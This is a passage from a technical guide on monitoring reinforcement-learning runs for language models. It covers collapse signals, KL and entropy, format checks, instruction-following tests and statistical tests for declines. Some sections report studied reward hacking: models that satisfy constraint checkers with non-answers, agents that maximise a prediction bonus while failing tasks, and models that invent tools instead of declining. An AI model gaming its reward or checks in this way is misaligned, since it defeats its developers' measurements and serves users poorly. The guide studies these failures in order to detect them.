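The method can't predict an exploit that nobody has noticed, because it needs a detector for the hack in question, as well as reference runs on the same pool of problems. The halfway mark is also a poor alarm, because by then the policy is cheating about half the time. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) uses an even later marker, the collapse step, where the accuracy of a reward based on majority vote falls below 1%. Across seven models, those that collapsed later in this test gained more from ordinary RLVR. The collapse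 step is therefore useful for choosing a starting model, but it comes far too late to protect the run itself.

### Groups with identical rewards

GRPO learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all get the same reward, so the share of such groups shows how much of each batch the software is wasting. If every rollout has the same chance p of success and a group has G rollouts, the chance of an identical group is:

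p^G + (1 − p)^G

If a policy solves a task with probability p, the chance that a group of 16 answers is all right or all wrong is almost zero at p = 0.5, 19% at p = 0.9, and 85% at either p = 0.99 or p = 0.01. A high share of such groups can mean that the policy has mastered the tasks or that it almost never solves them, so the log should record all-right and all-wrong groups separately.

A model can keep improving even when most training steps contribute nothing. One of Verma's runs, with a 32-billion-parameter model, had a loss of exactly zero on 70% of its steps and still improved on the rest. When a step has no mixed groups, the model has nothing to learn from. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes software for training coding agents, includes a collapsed run where this happened at two of the last three steps.

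Small bonus rewards can make this count misleading. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained agents in a simulated household and gave them a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. When every rollout in a group fails, the bonus accounts for nearly all the difference in their rewards. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which scales these tiny differences up to full-size advantages. The largest advantages were between 7 and 9 at all three bonus weights Wang tried (0.01, 0.03 and 0.1).

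All eleven runs that kept this bonus under the standard normalization failed to recover. In the household simulation, the agents ended up predicting their observations perfectly but completing almost no tasks. A log that compared total rewards would have counted many groups in which every attempt failed as mixed and healthy. Developers who add bonuses should use the task reward alone when counting groups with identical rewards.

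### Length, entropy and KL divergence

**Response length and truncation.** Average length is the number of generated tokens divided by the number of rollouts. The truncation rate is the share of rollouts that reach the token limit before they finish. Truncation ranks above average length because an unfinished answer usually gets no reward, however good the reasoning. Verma also recommends logging tokens per correct answer, which rises when answers get longer but no more of them are correct.

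**Entropy.** At each position the model assigns a probability p to every possible next token, and the entropy is:

H = −Σ p log p

The logged entropy is an average over all generated tokens. A position where two tokens are equally likely has an entropy of 0.69 nats, which falls to 0.06 if one of them has a probability of 99%. As entropy approaches zero, the rollouts in a group become nearly identical, leaving few differences for GRPO to compare. A sudden rise is also dangerous because it can mean the policy has begun to produce noise.

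Varied output doesn't guarantee useful learning. In experiments by Rahman and colleagues, the Llama models produced more varied output than the Qwen models throughout training but did worse on new problems.

**KL divergence.** This measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. For each sampled token, let r be the starting model's probability divided by the current policy's. Two common estimates average one of these over the tokens:

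K1 = −log r

K3 = (r − 1) − log r

K1 can be positive or negative, so large changes can cancel out. If r is 2 for one token and 0.5 for another, K1 averages zero, while K3 averages 0.25. K3 is never negative, so it is safer to plot. KL should be measured against the original starting model, because in runs that keep replacing the reference copy, as R1-Zero's did, KL against the latest copy drops back to zero at each replacement.

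KL measures how far the model has moved but not whether the move was good. In one example, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow complex instructions, with Gemini 3 Flash grading each answer against a list of criteria. They used 321 training prompts and tested the model on 81 validation prompts every five steps.

| | Early in the run | At its best | At the end |
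|---|---|---|---|
| Validation score | 0.756 | 0.795 (step 25) | 0.629 (step 45) |
| Average training score | 0.774 | 0.825 | 0.698 |
| Average response length, in tokens | 1,158 | 782 | 1,452 |

(The training scores and lengths are averages over the first, third and fifth of five passes through the data.)

The model performed well below its starting level by the end of the run, but a developer who watched only KL from the reference model and format compliance would have thought the run was healthy. KL stayed under 0.003 throughout, and format compliance hovered around 0.80 with no trend.

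Entropy fell from 1.0 to 0.3, and the training score dropped in the last two passes, so this was not a case of reward rising while quality fell. Length fell and then rose, which would have been easy to misread because a straight line fitted to all 50 steps showed no detectable trend.

Rao and Callison-Burch ran the experiment once, with a model as judge. They picked step 25 because it had the highest validation score, so the 0.795 is probably slightly inflated. Even so, one run is enough to show that a low KL and a stable format don't guarantee quality.

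### When the rollout and training programs disagree

Large runs also need a measure of the mismatch between the rollout and training programs. For each token the difference is:

δ = log(training program's probability) − log(rollout program's probability)

*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* splits the total change in a token's probability into an update ratio (new over old, both from the training program) and a mismatch ratio (training program over rollout program). When the training program recomputes the old probabilities, clipping acts only on the update ratio, so the log should track the mismatch ratio separately.

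The average of δ can stay small even when a few tokens differ enough to destabilize training. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a technical report on a multimodal model, describes answers in which one token had a probability above 0.4 in the rollout program and about 0.01 in the training program, while the other tokens differed by about 0.001. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, that one token raises the average difference only from 0.001 to about 0.0014. The developers therefore counted the answers in each batch with at least one token that differed by more than 0.4. This count rose together with entropy and the gradient norm (the size of the update computed from the training data), and strictly filtering out the affected data stabilized training.

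A more direct check, used in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, is whether an update makes tokens from good rollouts more likely and tokens from bad ones less likely, as it should. During the first ten steps of one run, 17.3% of tokens moved the wrong way, compared with none when the rollout program was perfectly matched. This might make a good early test of a new training setup, but the study did not examine whether the percentage predicts a later collapse.

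### Do some signals turn first?

Verma argues that the signals change in a fixed order, starting with entropy and the model's strategy, then KL and clipping, and finally the reward and the held-out score. He estimates that a real change in the model takes 50 to 100 steps to show up in the reward, and elsewhere says that process measures give 30 to 100 steps of warning before the reward breaks. If he is right, a developer could catch most failures early and should be slow to stop a run whose reward has gone flat.

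The figures come only from Verma's runs on one or a few GPUs, and he warns that the delay is not a universal constant. His proposed method for measuring it shifts the reward curve against the held-out curve and picks the shift with the highest correlation. Because the method tries only shifts in which the reward comes later, it can't detect cases where the held-out score is the slower of the two. And if both trail the model's real ability, as he says, comparing them can't show by how much.

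Nobody appears to have replicated the 50-to-100-step figure. Several studies do report when a signal moved relative to the decline:

| Source | Signal | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Wang | Entropy, prediction accuracy and length combined | 73, 53 and 13 steps before three collapses |
| Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision* | Response length | About 200 steps before |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mismatch between programs | At the same time |
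| *LEGO-RL* | Agreement between programs | 4 steps after learning stopped |
| *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* | KL between successive policies | After the reward had begun to fall |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | KL from the starting model | No warning |

Wang's result is the best evidence for early warning. He fixed the rule before applying it to these collapses, and it detected all three, with at most one false alarm in eleven runs that looked healthy. But he designed it around a failure caused by his own bonus reward, and the warning time varied more than fivefold.

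Zhang and colleagues saw the average answer grow from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 at around step 100, in both a 4-billion and an 8-billion-parameter model. The smaller model collapsed near step 300. The longer answers could plausibly explain this, since the researchers prove that mismatch causes an error in the update that is at most proportional to the square of the answer's length, so tripling the length raises that limit ninefold. When they began cutting the learning rate some time after the surge, at step 204 for the smaller model and step 160 for the larger, both runs stayed stable.

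That makes answer length a promising signal for this kind of failure. However, the researchers chose it after looking through many measures, and they did not report how often answer length surges without a collapse. Answers can also grow far longer while a model improves, as R1-Zero's did.

The mismatch studies contradict the proposed order. In one GRPO run in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch*, the reward fell first, from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, while KL stayed nearly flat for the first 700. The gradient norm spiked only later. The paper measured KL between each new policy and the one just before it, so KL from the starting model might have behaved differently. KL did rise noticeably in a variant that used the rollout program's own probabilities in the update.

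In the *LEGO-RL* run, training reward fell from 0.351 to 0.050 and validation reward from 0.230 to 0.014 within 29 steps. Learning stopped at step 17, but agreement between the two programs dropped below 0.95 only at step 21. A developer who allowed 50 steps for the reward to catch up, or who ran a held-out test only every 50 steps as some of the studies here did, would have acted only after the collapse.

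A delay measured in steps also transfers poorly from one run to another, because a step may cover a few hundred rollouts or many thousands, and a higher learning rate changes the model more per step. A team that wants to use a delay has to measure it on its own earlier runs.

A much larger test suggests that failures are hard to forecast in general. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, gave forecasting programs and language models the first 20% of a training curve, along with the run's settings and code, and asked them to predict the rest. They used 682 real runs, 150 of them from reinforcement learning. On reward curves, the best language model had 43% less error than a forecast that repeated the last value, and the best curve-fitting method in the main comparison had 13% less. But no method reliably predicted which runs would fail. Every method also lost most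 of its skill on runs that volunteers had shared online with sparse logs.

Zhao and colleagues supplied only one main curve per run, so a developer with a full set of measures may do better. Even so, the evidence doesn't justify continuing or pausing a run on process measures alone. Held-out tests are still needed when entropy and KL are steady. If either changes suddenly, there is good reason to run the test and a trusted re-score immediately rather than wait for the next scheduled test.

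## Format validity and instruction following

Held-out accuracy counts an answer as wrong whether the model made a math mistake or solved the problem but omitted a closing tag. These faults need different fixes, so the log should record them separately. Format validity is the share of outputs that a program can parse and that follow the required structure. Instruction following is how often the model obeys explicit requests about its answer, such as a word limit. A model can have perfect format validity and still follow instructions poorly, because training usually rewards the same structure on every task, which gives the model constant practice at it, while users' requests vary and the verifier may not check them.

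### Five format checks

| Check | An output fails if | What can look like a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | The parser finds no answer in it | A right answer in a place the parser doesn't search |
| Required tags | A tag is missing, unclosed or out of order | A change in the chat template |
| Finished answer | It reaches the token limit before the final answer | A limit too low for the task |
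| Language | The prose drifts out of the requested language | Code, formulas or foreign names |
| Tool calls | It names a tool that isn't on offer, or the arguments don't fit | A fault in the tool server |

A single format score can hide large differences between checks, such as whether outputs contain the required code block and whether they finish within the token limit. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon trained a 106-billion-parameter model in a series of reinforcement learning stages. At the start of the coding stage, 98% to 100% of outputs already had the required code block, so the team added no format penalty. But 11% to 28% of the rollouts in each batch hit the limit of 64,000 tokens. After the team doubled the limit, fewer than 0.1% hit the new one, and coding accuracy rose a little further.

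The same team labeled rollouts that failed because of a crashed sandbox or a dropped connection, and removed them before computing advantages. Evaluations should also label and remove these rollouts, or infrastructure failures will look like a drop in valid output.

The tool check misses calls that are valid but wrong for the task. For example, a parser will accept a calculator call made in response to a question about the weather, so catching this error requires a behavioral test.

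### Splitting a fall in accuracy

If the evaluation counts every invalid output as wrong, then:

accuracy = valid share × accuracy among valid outputs

In a hypothetical run with a held-out test of 1,000 questions, 980 outputs are valid and 600 are correct at the first checkpoint. At a later checkpoint, 930 are valid and 550 are correct.

| | First checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 55% |
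| Valid share | 98% | 93% |
| Accuracy among valid outputs | 61.2% | 59.1% |

The fall of 5 points then splits into two parts:

format: (0.98 − 0.93) × 61.2 ≈ 3.1 points

wrong answers in valid outputs: 0.93 × (61.2 − 59.1) ≈ 1.9 points

Using the later accuracy for the first part and the earlier valid share for the second gives 3.0 and 2.0, so the order hardly matters here. (Whether a fall of 5 points is more than noise is a separate question.)

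The split assumes that the invalid outputs would have been right about as often as the valid ones, which may be badly wrong. Format explains none of the fall if the 50 extra invalid outputs all came from hard problems that the model would have failed anyway, and all of it if they all contained right answers. Truncation probably makes the true figure closer to the first case, since long answers tend to go with hard problems.

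*Does Learning Protein Folding Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2026) makes the same split for a model before and after training, but warns that this diagnostic doesn't show what accuracy would have been with the format held fixed. The paper also compares the two models on only the 1,160 questions for which the original model gave a valid output. Accuracy on those rose from 27.1% to 32.5%, so better formatting can't explain the entire gain. For a declining run, the equivalent check compares accuracy on the questions for which both checkpoints gave valid outputs.

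### Strict and lenient parsers

A more direct way to measure the format part is to score the stored outputs twice, once with a strict parser that accepts an answer only in the required place and once with a lenient one that accepts it anywhere in the text. Suppose the lenient parser finds 10 more right answers than the strict one at the invented run's first checkpoint and 35 more at the later one. Accuracy under the lenient parser then falls from 61% to 58.5%, so format explains 2.5 of the 5 points lost, rather than the 3.1 estimated from the split.

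A team needs both parsers. With only the strict one, it would see a 5-point drop and might conclude that the model's math had got much worse. It would miss that 7% of outputs now break the software that has to read them if it had only the lenient one.

*The Format Tax* (2026) shows how lenient scoring can hide invalid formatting. It tested models on answers in formats such as JSON, using a lenient parser that ignored the format. In an extreme case, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model got 64.2% right, although only 39.3% of its outputs were valid. Forcing the models to produce valid output raised the average valid share from 55.7% to 92.2%, but average accuracy under the lenient parser fell from 57.3% to 55.7%, so better formatting is not evidence of better answers. The models had no extra training, so these figures concern measurement, not the effects of reinforcement learning.

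Formatting errors can also make a model look worse at reasoning than it is. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares models trained on different combinations of rewards. Under strict parsing of grade-school math answers, a model trained with three rewards scored 58.5% and one trained with a larger combination scored 66.0%. Under flexible parsing, the gap nearly disappeared, with scores of 67.7% and 67.3%, because the first model had often put a right answer in the wrong kind of tag.

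Reinforcement learning can change where a model puts its answer, which makes comparisons between checkpoints especially unreliable. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared four released pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each with one model from before math training and one from after. On multiple-choice questions outside math, the average gain was 22.5 points when answers were extracted with parsers copied from public code. It was 4.0 points on the same outputs with Lyu's own parser, which reads an answer either in the text or in the LaTeX box that math models use. The original models had mostly stated their answers in ordinary sentences, and training taught them to use the box.

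The result depends heavily on the parser. For one pair of models on a set of science questions, the same text showed a gain of 30.6 points with two parsers, a gain of 1.0 with a third and a loss of 1.8 with a fourth. The result also depends on the model. For a 32-billion-parameter pair with a different training recipe, format accounted for only about 2% of the reported gain, because the original model already put its answers in the box when asked.

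A lenient parser can also raise a false alarm. In a pilot with a Llama model, training moved answers to places that Lyu's parser doesn't read, and the parser's results showed a loss of 19 points. When two parsers show changes in opposite directions, someone should read a sample of the outputs they score differently. Lyu used language models for this on the four main pairs. The models' readings matched the parser's on 98.6% of the answers it had read, and the models found an answer that the parser had missed in about a tenth of all responses.

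### Testing instruction following

The best-known test is IFEval, which has 541 prompts with one to three requests each, drawn from 25 types that a program can check. IFBench is a newer test with 58 kinds of request chosen to differ from those in training data. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that IFBench exposed severe overfitting in earlier models.

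*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MathIF, a test for reasoning models that adds one, two or three requests to each of 420 math problems, such as answering entirely in lowercase or ending with a fixed phrase. Qwen3-14B, the best of the 23 models tested, followed all the requests in only 50.7% of prompts. The requests also lowered its share of correct answers from 71.4% to 64.3%. A held-out math test should therefore keep the same wording and format requests throughout a run.

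Scores from different papers are often not comparable. Prompt-level scoring requires a response to obey every request in the prompt, while instruction-level scoring counts each request separately. If a model obeys each of three requests 80% of the time, independently, its instruction-level score is 80% but its prompt-level score is 0.8³, or 51%. IFEval also has a loose version that allows small deviations, such as Markdown around the answer.

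### What training does to instruction following

A table in the appendix to *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* looks alarming. It compares three reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they came from:

| Original model | IFEval before | Reasoning model | IFEval after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 90.4% | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 78.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 81.0% | s1-32B | 58.0% |
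| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 80.0% | OlympicCoder-32B | 57.1% |

But all three reasoning models learned by imitating worked solutions, with no reinforcement learning for reasoning, so the table provides evidence about imitation but little about the effects of RLVR.

Fu and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison in which they trained four Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on math problems, once with a reward for correct answers alone and once with a small bonus added for using the reasoning tags. The table gives the share of MathIF prompts in which each model followed every instruction.

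| Model | Before training | After GRPO | After GRPO with a format bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0% | 9.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0% | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3% | 8.3% | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8% | 7.9% | 7.9% |

All four models got worse at following instructions under the plain reward, while their average math scores rose by between 6 and 15 points. Three of them followed 2, 4 and 8 fewer prompts out of 420, which could easily be chance. Only the general 7-billion-parameter model got much worse (23 fewer prompts), and the format bonus reversed most of that drop but lowered math scores somewhat. Imitation alone reduced the same model's instruction-following score to 7.9%. These models followed few instructions to begin with, so the experiment can't show how much a model that starts at 90% could lose.

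Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, trained Qwen3-8B-Base on math and found that its first-try success on IFEval rose by 6.5 points, but the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts succeeded fell by 9.8 points. After training, there were more prompts on which the model succeeded every time or never, which leaves less for a later stage of instruction training to learn from. The same pattern appeared in a second model and on IFBench, though each setting had only one training run.

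Amazon's later stages, which trained tool use, barely changed the model's IFEval score, which went from 94.7% to 96.2% and then to 95.7%. The evidence suggests that RLVR on other tasks sometimes damages instruction following, but usually by much less than the imitation results imply.

### A steady score and a new fault

Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) show in *The Reasoning Trap* how much a steady IFEval score can miss. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reason and then call tools. For each of 296 tools, they wrote a question that the model could answer only with that tool, then withheld the tool. The model had no tools in one version of the test and only an irrelevant tool in the other. The right response in both was to say that the task was impossible. A language model judged whether each response invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

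| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 62.4 | 59.8 |
| ComplexBench (harder, combined instructions) | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| Multi-turn tool calling | 13.6 | 23.5 |
| Invented a tool when none was available | 34.8% | 90.2% |
| Invented or misused a tool when given an irrelevant one | 54.7% | 100.0% |

The model had almost lost the ability to decline, but a developer watching only the first three rows would have seen a useful gain with a small drawback. Hallucination also rose when the researchers trained the model on grade-school math, so the failure isn't limited to training on tools.

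Yin and colleagues attribute most of the rise to reasoning. When they ran the same tool training without the reasoning step, the model invented tools in 41.4% of cases, compared with 90.2% with reasoning. But the model trained without reasoning also learned much less. Its reward on the training task's validation set rose from 0.22 to only 0.28, while the reasoning version reached 0.45, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of reasoning from that of learning more. Every question in the test was also impossible, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. A run that trains on tools should be tested on both possible and impossible tasks.

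### The cost of reasoning at answer time

A reasoning model can ignore an instruction because of how it was trained, or because it reasoned before answering. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, measured the second effect by prompting models to think step by step, without changing their weights. On IFEval, 13 of 14 models did worse. Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, a larger drop than in any of the GRPO comparisons above.

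Reasoning can improve format validity and damage instruction following in the same model. Li and colleagues read through the cases where reasoning made a difference. Reasoning helped with structure, such as producing valid JSON, and with unusual wording requirements, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when the model focused on the content and missed a simple limit, or added a helpful explanation that broke a rule.

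The harm from turning on reasoning varies a lot. Turning on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's built-in reasoning mode lowered its score only from 90.6% to 90.2%. In tests by Yin and colleagues, turning on reasoning in Qwen3-8B raised the hallucination rate from 36.2% to 56.8% when the model had an irrelevant tool, but only from 4.1% to 5.4% when it had none.

Length seems to be part of the cause. Fu and colleagues made a small model think longer by adding the word "Wait" each time it was about to stop, and the model followed fewer instructions as they did this more often. Repeating the instructions at the end of the reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's MathIF score from 43.8% to 59.3%, but lowered its share of correct answers from 70.0% to 63.8%. Such a simple change would not help this much if the ability to follow these instructions were gone from the model's weights.

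Training can make this cost larger by making answers longer. When Fu and colleagues gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model more reinforcement learning with different limits on rollout length, the results were:

| Limit on rollout length | MathIF, all requests obeyed | Average math score |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.1% | 36.1 |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.1% | 28.7 |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.4% | 36.3 |
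| 4,000 tokens | 16.9% | 40.0 |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.3% | 39.8 |

The trend is uneven and the differences are small, but the model with the shortest limit followed instructions best and did worst at math.

A developer can separate the two effects by testing both the starting model and the current checkpoint with reasoning on and off. If the score has fallen in both modes, the training has probably damaged the ability itself. If it has fallen only with reasoning on, the longer or different reasoning is the more likely cause, and changing how the model reasons at answer time may be enough to fix the problem. Before-and-after tables often compare the starting model without reasoning to the checkpoint with reasoning, which mixes the two effects.

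### Putting instruction tasks into the reward

The obvious way to protect instruction following is to reward it, and the gains can be large. Amazon's instruction stage raised scores on IFEval from 90.5% to 94.5% and on IFBench from 63.8% to 77.8%. Reasoning held up, with scores rising 3.2 points on science questions and falling 1.2 points on AIME 2025.

A test is no longer independent when its types of request overlap with the training set. For this reason, the 2026 paper *Mitigating Exploration Bias in RL for Multi-Instruction Following* treats IFEval as an in-domain test and uses IFBench as its main test. This protects against a model that has merely learned 25 familiar types of request, but not against a shortcut that works on every type.

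*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) reports a shortcut in instruction-following tests. The checkers test only the added constraint, so a response can pass without answering the user's question. Asked for an explanation containing exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and got full credit. The researchers then used these checks as the reward to train models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters in five configurations. The share of IFBench prompts in which the models met every constraint rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, but a judge's average rating of the responses fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

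The rating fell by 1.26 points even on prompts where the model met the constraints both before and after training, so the some loss of quality that is natural with awkward requests doesn't explain this result. The models also improved on only 14 of 45 comparisons across three broader tests of instruction following. In this case, a rising IFBench score was a sign of reward hacking, even though the benchmark's types of request were new to the models.

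The same thing seems to happen when instruction tasks are only part of the RLVR mix, as they were for the public OLMo 3 models. Yoon and colleagues compared three pairs of these models from before and after RLVR. In every pair, the model after RLVR met more constraints but gave worse answers. This is weaker evidence, because the other tasks could have contributed.

Yoon and colleagues' remedy uses the starting model as a reference:

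1. Before training, the starting model answers each question with and without the added constraints.
2. The software calculates how probable each of the two answers is for the starting model when it sees only the question. These two values set a range.
3. During training, a rollout that passes at least one check gets a small bonus if its own probability is inside the range. Below the range it gets the ordinary reward, and above it nothing, since very predictable text is often repetition.

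This raised the share of prompts with every constraint met to 34.6%, a smaller gain than the plain reward produced, and kept the quality rating at 4.59. Another option is to reward content directly. *LIFT* (2026), a set of document-drafting tasks, combines programmatic checks with a model's judgment of what each section must contain, and reports less reward hacking than with purely lexical rewards. Amazon's team also used a judge for requests that no program could check, and saw no serious hacking. Its model's score on AdvancedIF, a broader test graded by rubric, also rose from 45.5% to 62.9%. That model was far larger than the ones Yoon and colleagues trained, so the judge may not fully explain these results.

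Instruction rewards can also reduce performance on reasoning tasks. When Wei and colleagues trained models only on instructions, the models began to open math responses with "Answer" instead of working through the problem, and they solved fewer competition problems even with 32 attempts. Forcing a step-by-step opening recovered some of the lost performance, so the models had kept much of their reasoning ability.

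Separate averages for math accuracy and instruction following can hide how rarely a model achieves both in the same response. On a set of MathIF prompts, Wei and colleagues' math-trained model was correct in 47.2% of responses and followed the instructions in 25.3%, but did both in only 11.8%. The instruction-trained model did both in 14.8%. If users need correct answers in a particular format, the log should include the percentage of responses that meet both requirements.

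A team that rewards instruction following therefore needs at least two tests that are not part of the reward. The first should use types of request that never appear in training. The second should take the outputs that passed the programmatic checks and have a judge not used in the reward rate how well each one answers the underlying question.

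## Telling a real decline from noise

Every score in the log is an estimate. A checkpoint that gets 60% might get 57% on different questions of the same kind, or 61% if it answered the same questions again. Pausing training after any fall will stop healthy runs, but ignoring small falls will let real declines continue, so a developer choosing the threshold for pausing needs to know how large a fall chance alone can produce.

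### The margin of error on one score

If a test has n independent questions and the model gets a share p of them right, the 95% margin of error (the half-width of the confidence interval) is:

half-width = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The square root is the standard error. About 95% of intervals built this way contain the accuracy the model would have on an unlimited supply of similar questions. The margin is widest at p = 0.5:

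| Questions | 95% half-width | Value of one question |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | ±16.3 points | 2.8 points |
| 100 | ±9.8 points | 1.0 point |
| 500 | ±4.4 points | 0.2 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | 0.1 points |

Verma at first chose checkpoints by their scores on about 36 questions per dataset. The best one scored 66.7% on one trivia dataset and 41.7% on another. On 500 questions per dataset, the scores were 55.6% and 35.0%.

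Part of that drop comes from picking the highest of many noisy scores, which favors lucky checkpoints. This can also trigger a pause rule that compares each new score with the best so far. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, but their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best of the ten scores will be about 2.3 points too high on average, so the next checkpoint will probably look worse even if nothing has changed. It helps to retest the best-scoring checkpoint before using it as a baseline.

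### Which variation bears on which question

| Source of variation | Question it bears on | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of test questions | Would the model also do worse on other questions of this kind? | Standard error across questions |
| Sampling of answers | Has the score on these questions really changed? | Have the same checkpoint answer again |
| Training seed | Would the same recipe decline again? | Repeat the training run |
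| Drift in the evaluation setup | Did both checkpoints take the same test? | Rerun an old checkpoint with today's setup |

The first two rows are sampling noise, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) divides into data noise and prediction noise. A decline has to exceed both to support conclusions about the model's general ability.

A seed is the number that starts a run's random choices. Variation between seeds can't show whether a particular checkpoint has got worse, but it matters for claims about a recipe, such as whether a repair worked. Verma uses a standard formula for the number of runs needed to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference Δ between two recipes:

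runs per recipe = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/Δ²

The standard deviation between seeds, σ, was about 5 points in his runs, so detecting a 5-point difference takes 16 runs per recipe, and detecting a 2-point difference takes nearly 100.

*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports much less variation, with a standard deviation below 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model trained on code and about 0.7 to 1.0 for a 7-billion-parameter one. At 0.5 points, the formula calls for only one run per recipe to detect a 2-point difference. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three fine-tuning runs that differed only in their seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a wider spread than any change to the recipe produced. Three runs are too few to estimate the variation precisely. The estimated standard deviation was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Developers should measure σ on their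 own runs instead of using a published figure.

Some apparent variation between seeds is sampling noise. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) looked at why runs with different seeds disagreed about which training problems were hard. Sampling new answers from one fixed checkpoint reproduced about 81% of the disagreement.

Drift in the evaluation setup can shift scores more than either kind of noise. Two of Verma's 500-question evaluations gave the same search agent average scores of 30.8% and 23.1%. He has not found the cause, but says possible causes include the test files, the tool description, the answer extraction and the state of the search index. More questions wouldn't have helped, because each test was measuring something slightly different. The best protection is to run the reference checkpoint and the new one through the same script, with the same software versions.

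*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes another useful control, a null test that compares two samples from the same model. Any difference must come from noise or a fault in the test, so a gate that often raises an alarm in this comparison is too sensitive.

### Comparing checkpoints on the same questions

Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 60% to 55% between two checkpoints, each tested on the same 500 questions. (Part of the fall may come from formatting, but that doesn't affect whether it is real.) Treating the two scores as independent samples gives:

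z = 0.05 / √(0.60 × 0.40/500 + 0.55 × 0.45/500) ≈ 1.6

The z value is the difference divided by its standard error. If there were no real change, z would be above 1.96 or below -1.96 only 5% of the time, so a value of 1.6 is weak evidence.

This calculation wastes information, because some questions are hard for both checkpoints and others are easy for both. A paired test compares the results question by question:

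| | Later checkpoint right | Later checkpoint wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **First checkpoint right** | 230 | 70 |
| **First checkpoint wrong** | 45 | 155 |

The model lost 70 answers and gained 45. The other 385 results didn't change, so they provide no evidence about the direction. If the model had not really changed, each of the 115 switches would have been equally likely to go either way. McNemar's test uses only those switches:

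z = (70 − 45) / √(70 + 45) ≈ 2.3

A split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, so the decline is probably real. Its size is much less certain, since the 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 9.2 points. To run this test, the developer has to save the result for every question as well as the average.

Treating related questions as independent makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that the correct standard error on a reading test was about three times the one calculated by assuming independence, because many questions shared a passage. If the 500 questions were 125 families of four whose results always changed together, the z value would halve to about 1.2. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, estimates the error by resampling whole families to account for this.

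Having the model answer each question several times reduces prediction noise. In Miller's worked example with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The comparison should use each question's average score, since ten answers to one question are not ten independent questions. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature (the randomness in the model's word choice) just to reduce noise, because this changes the behavior under test and can increase the variation between questions.

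Noise can also push an unchanged model past a fixed limit on lost accuracy. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a release gate that a model passes only if it improves on an exact paired test, with each family of items counted once. The model also fails if its accuracy falls by more than 5 points on an earlier test or more than 2 points on a fixed general test. If a 500-question test had 115 switched answers, as in the example, an unchanged model would fall by more than 2 points about 18% of the time. A 2-point limit therefore needs a larger test or a confirmation step.

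### The cost of looking repeatedly

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate is reasonable for one comparison, but a long run may include 20 checks. If they were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Checks within a run often share questions and a baseline, so the true figure is probably lower, though still far above 5%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of planned checks. With a 5% error rate and 20 checks, each check gets 0.25%. In a test that looks only for declines, this raises the threshold for z from 1.64 to 2.81, so the example's 2.3 would no longer trigger an alarm. The *evalci* library offers Holm's method, which is less strict. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 5%/m, the next with 5%/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Holm's method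 needs all the results at once, so it suits several metrics at one checkpoint better than checks spread over a run.

A sequential test lets the developer look after every question and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, used one to decide whether to accept changes to an agent's prompt. Reversed to look for declines, it works like a series of bets:

1. Start with a wealth of 1 and choose a bet λ between 0 and 1.
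2. Go through the questions in random order, ignoring those with the same result at both checkpoints.
3. Multiply the wealth by 1 + λ for each lost answer and by 1 − λ for each gained one.
4. Declare a decline if the wealth ever reaches 20.

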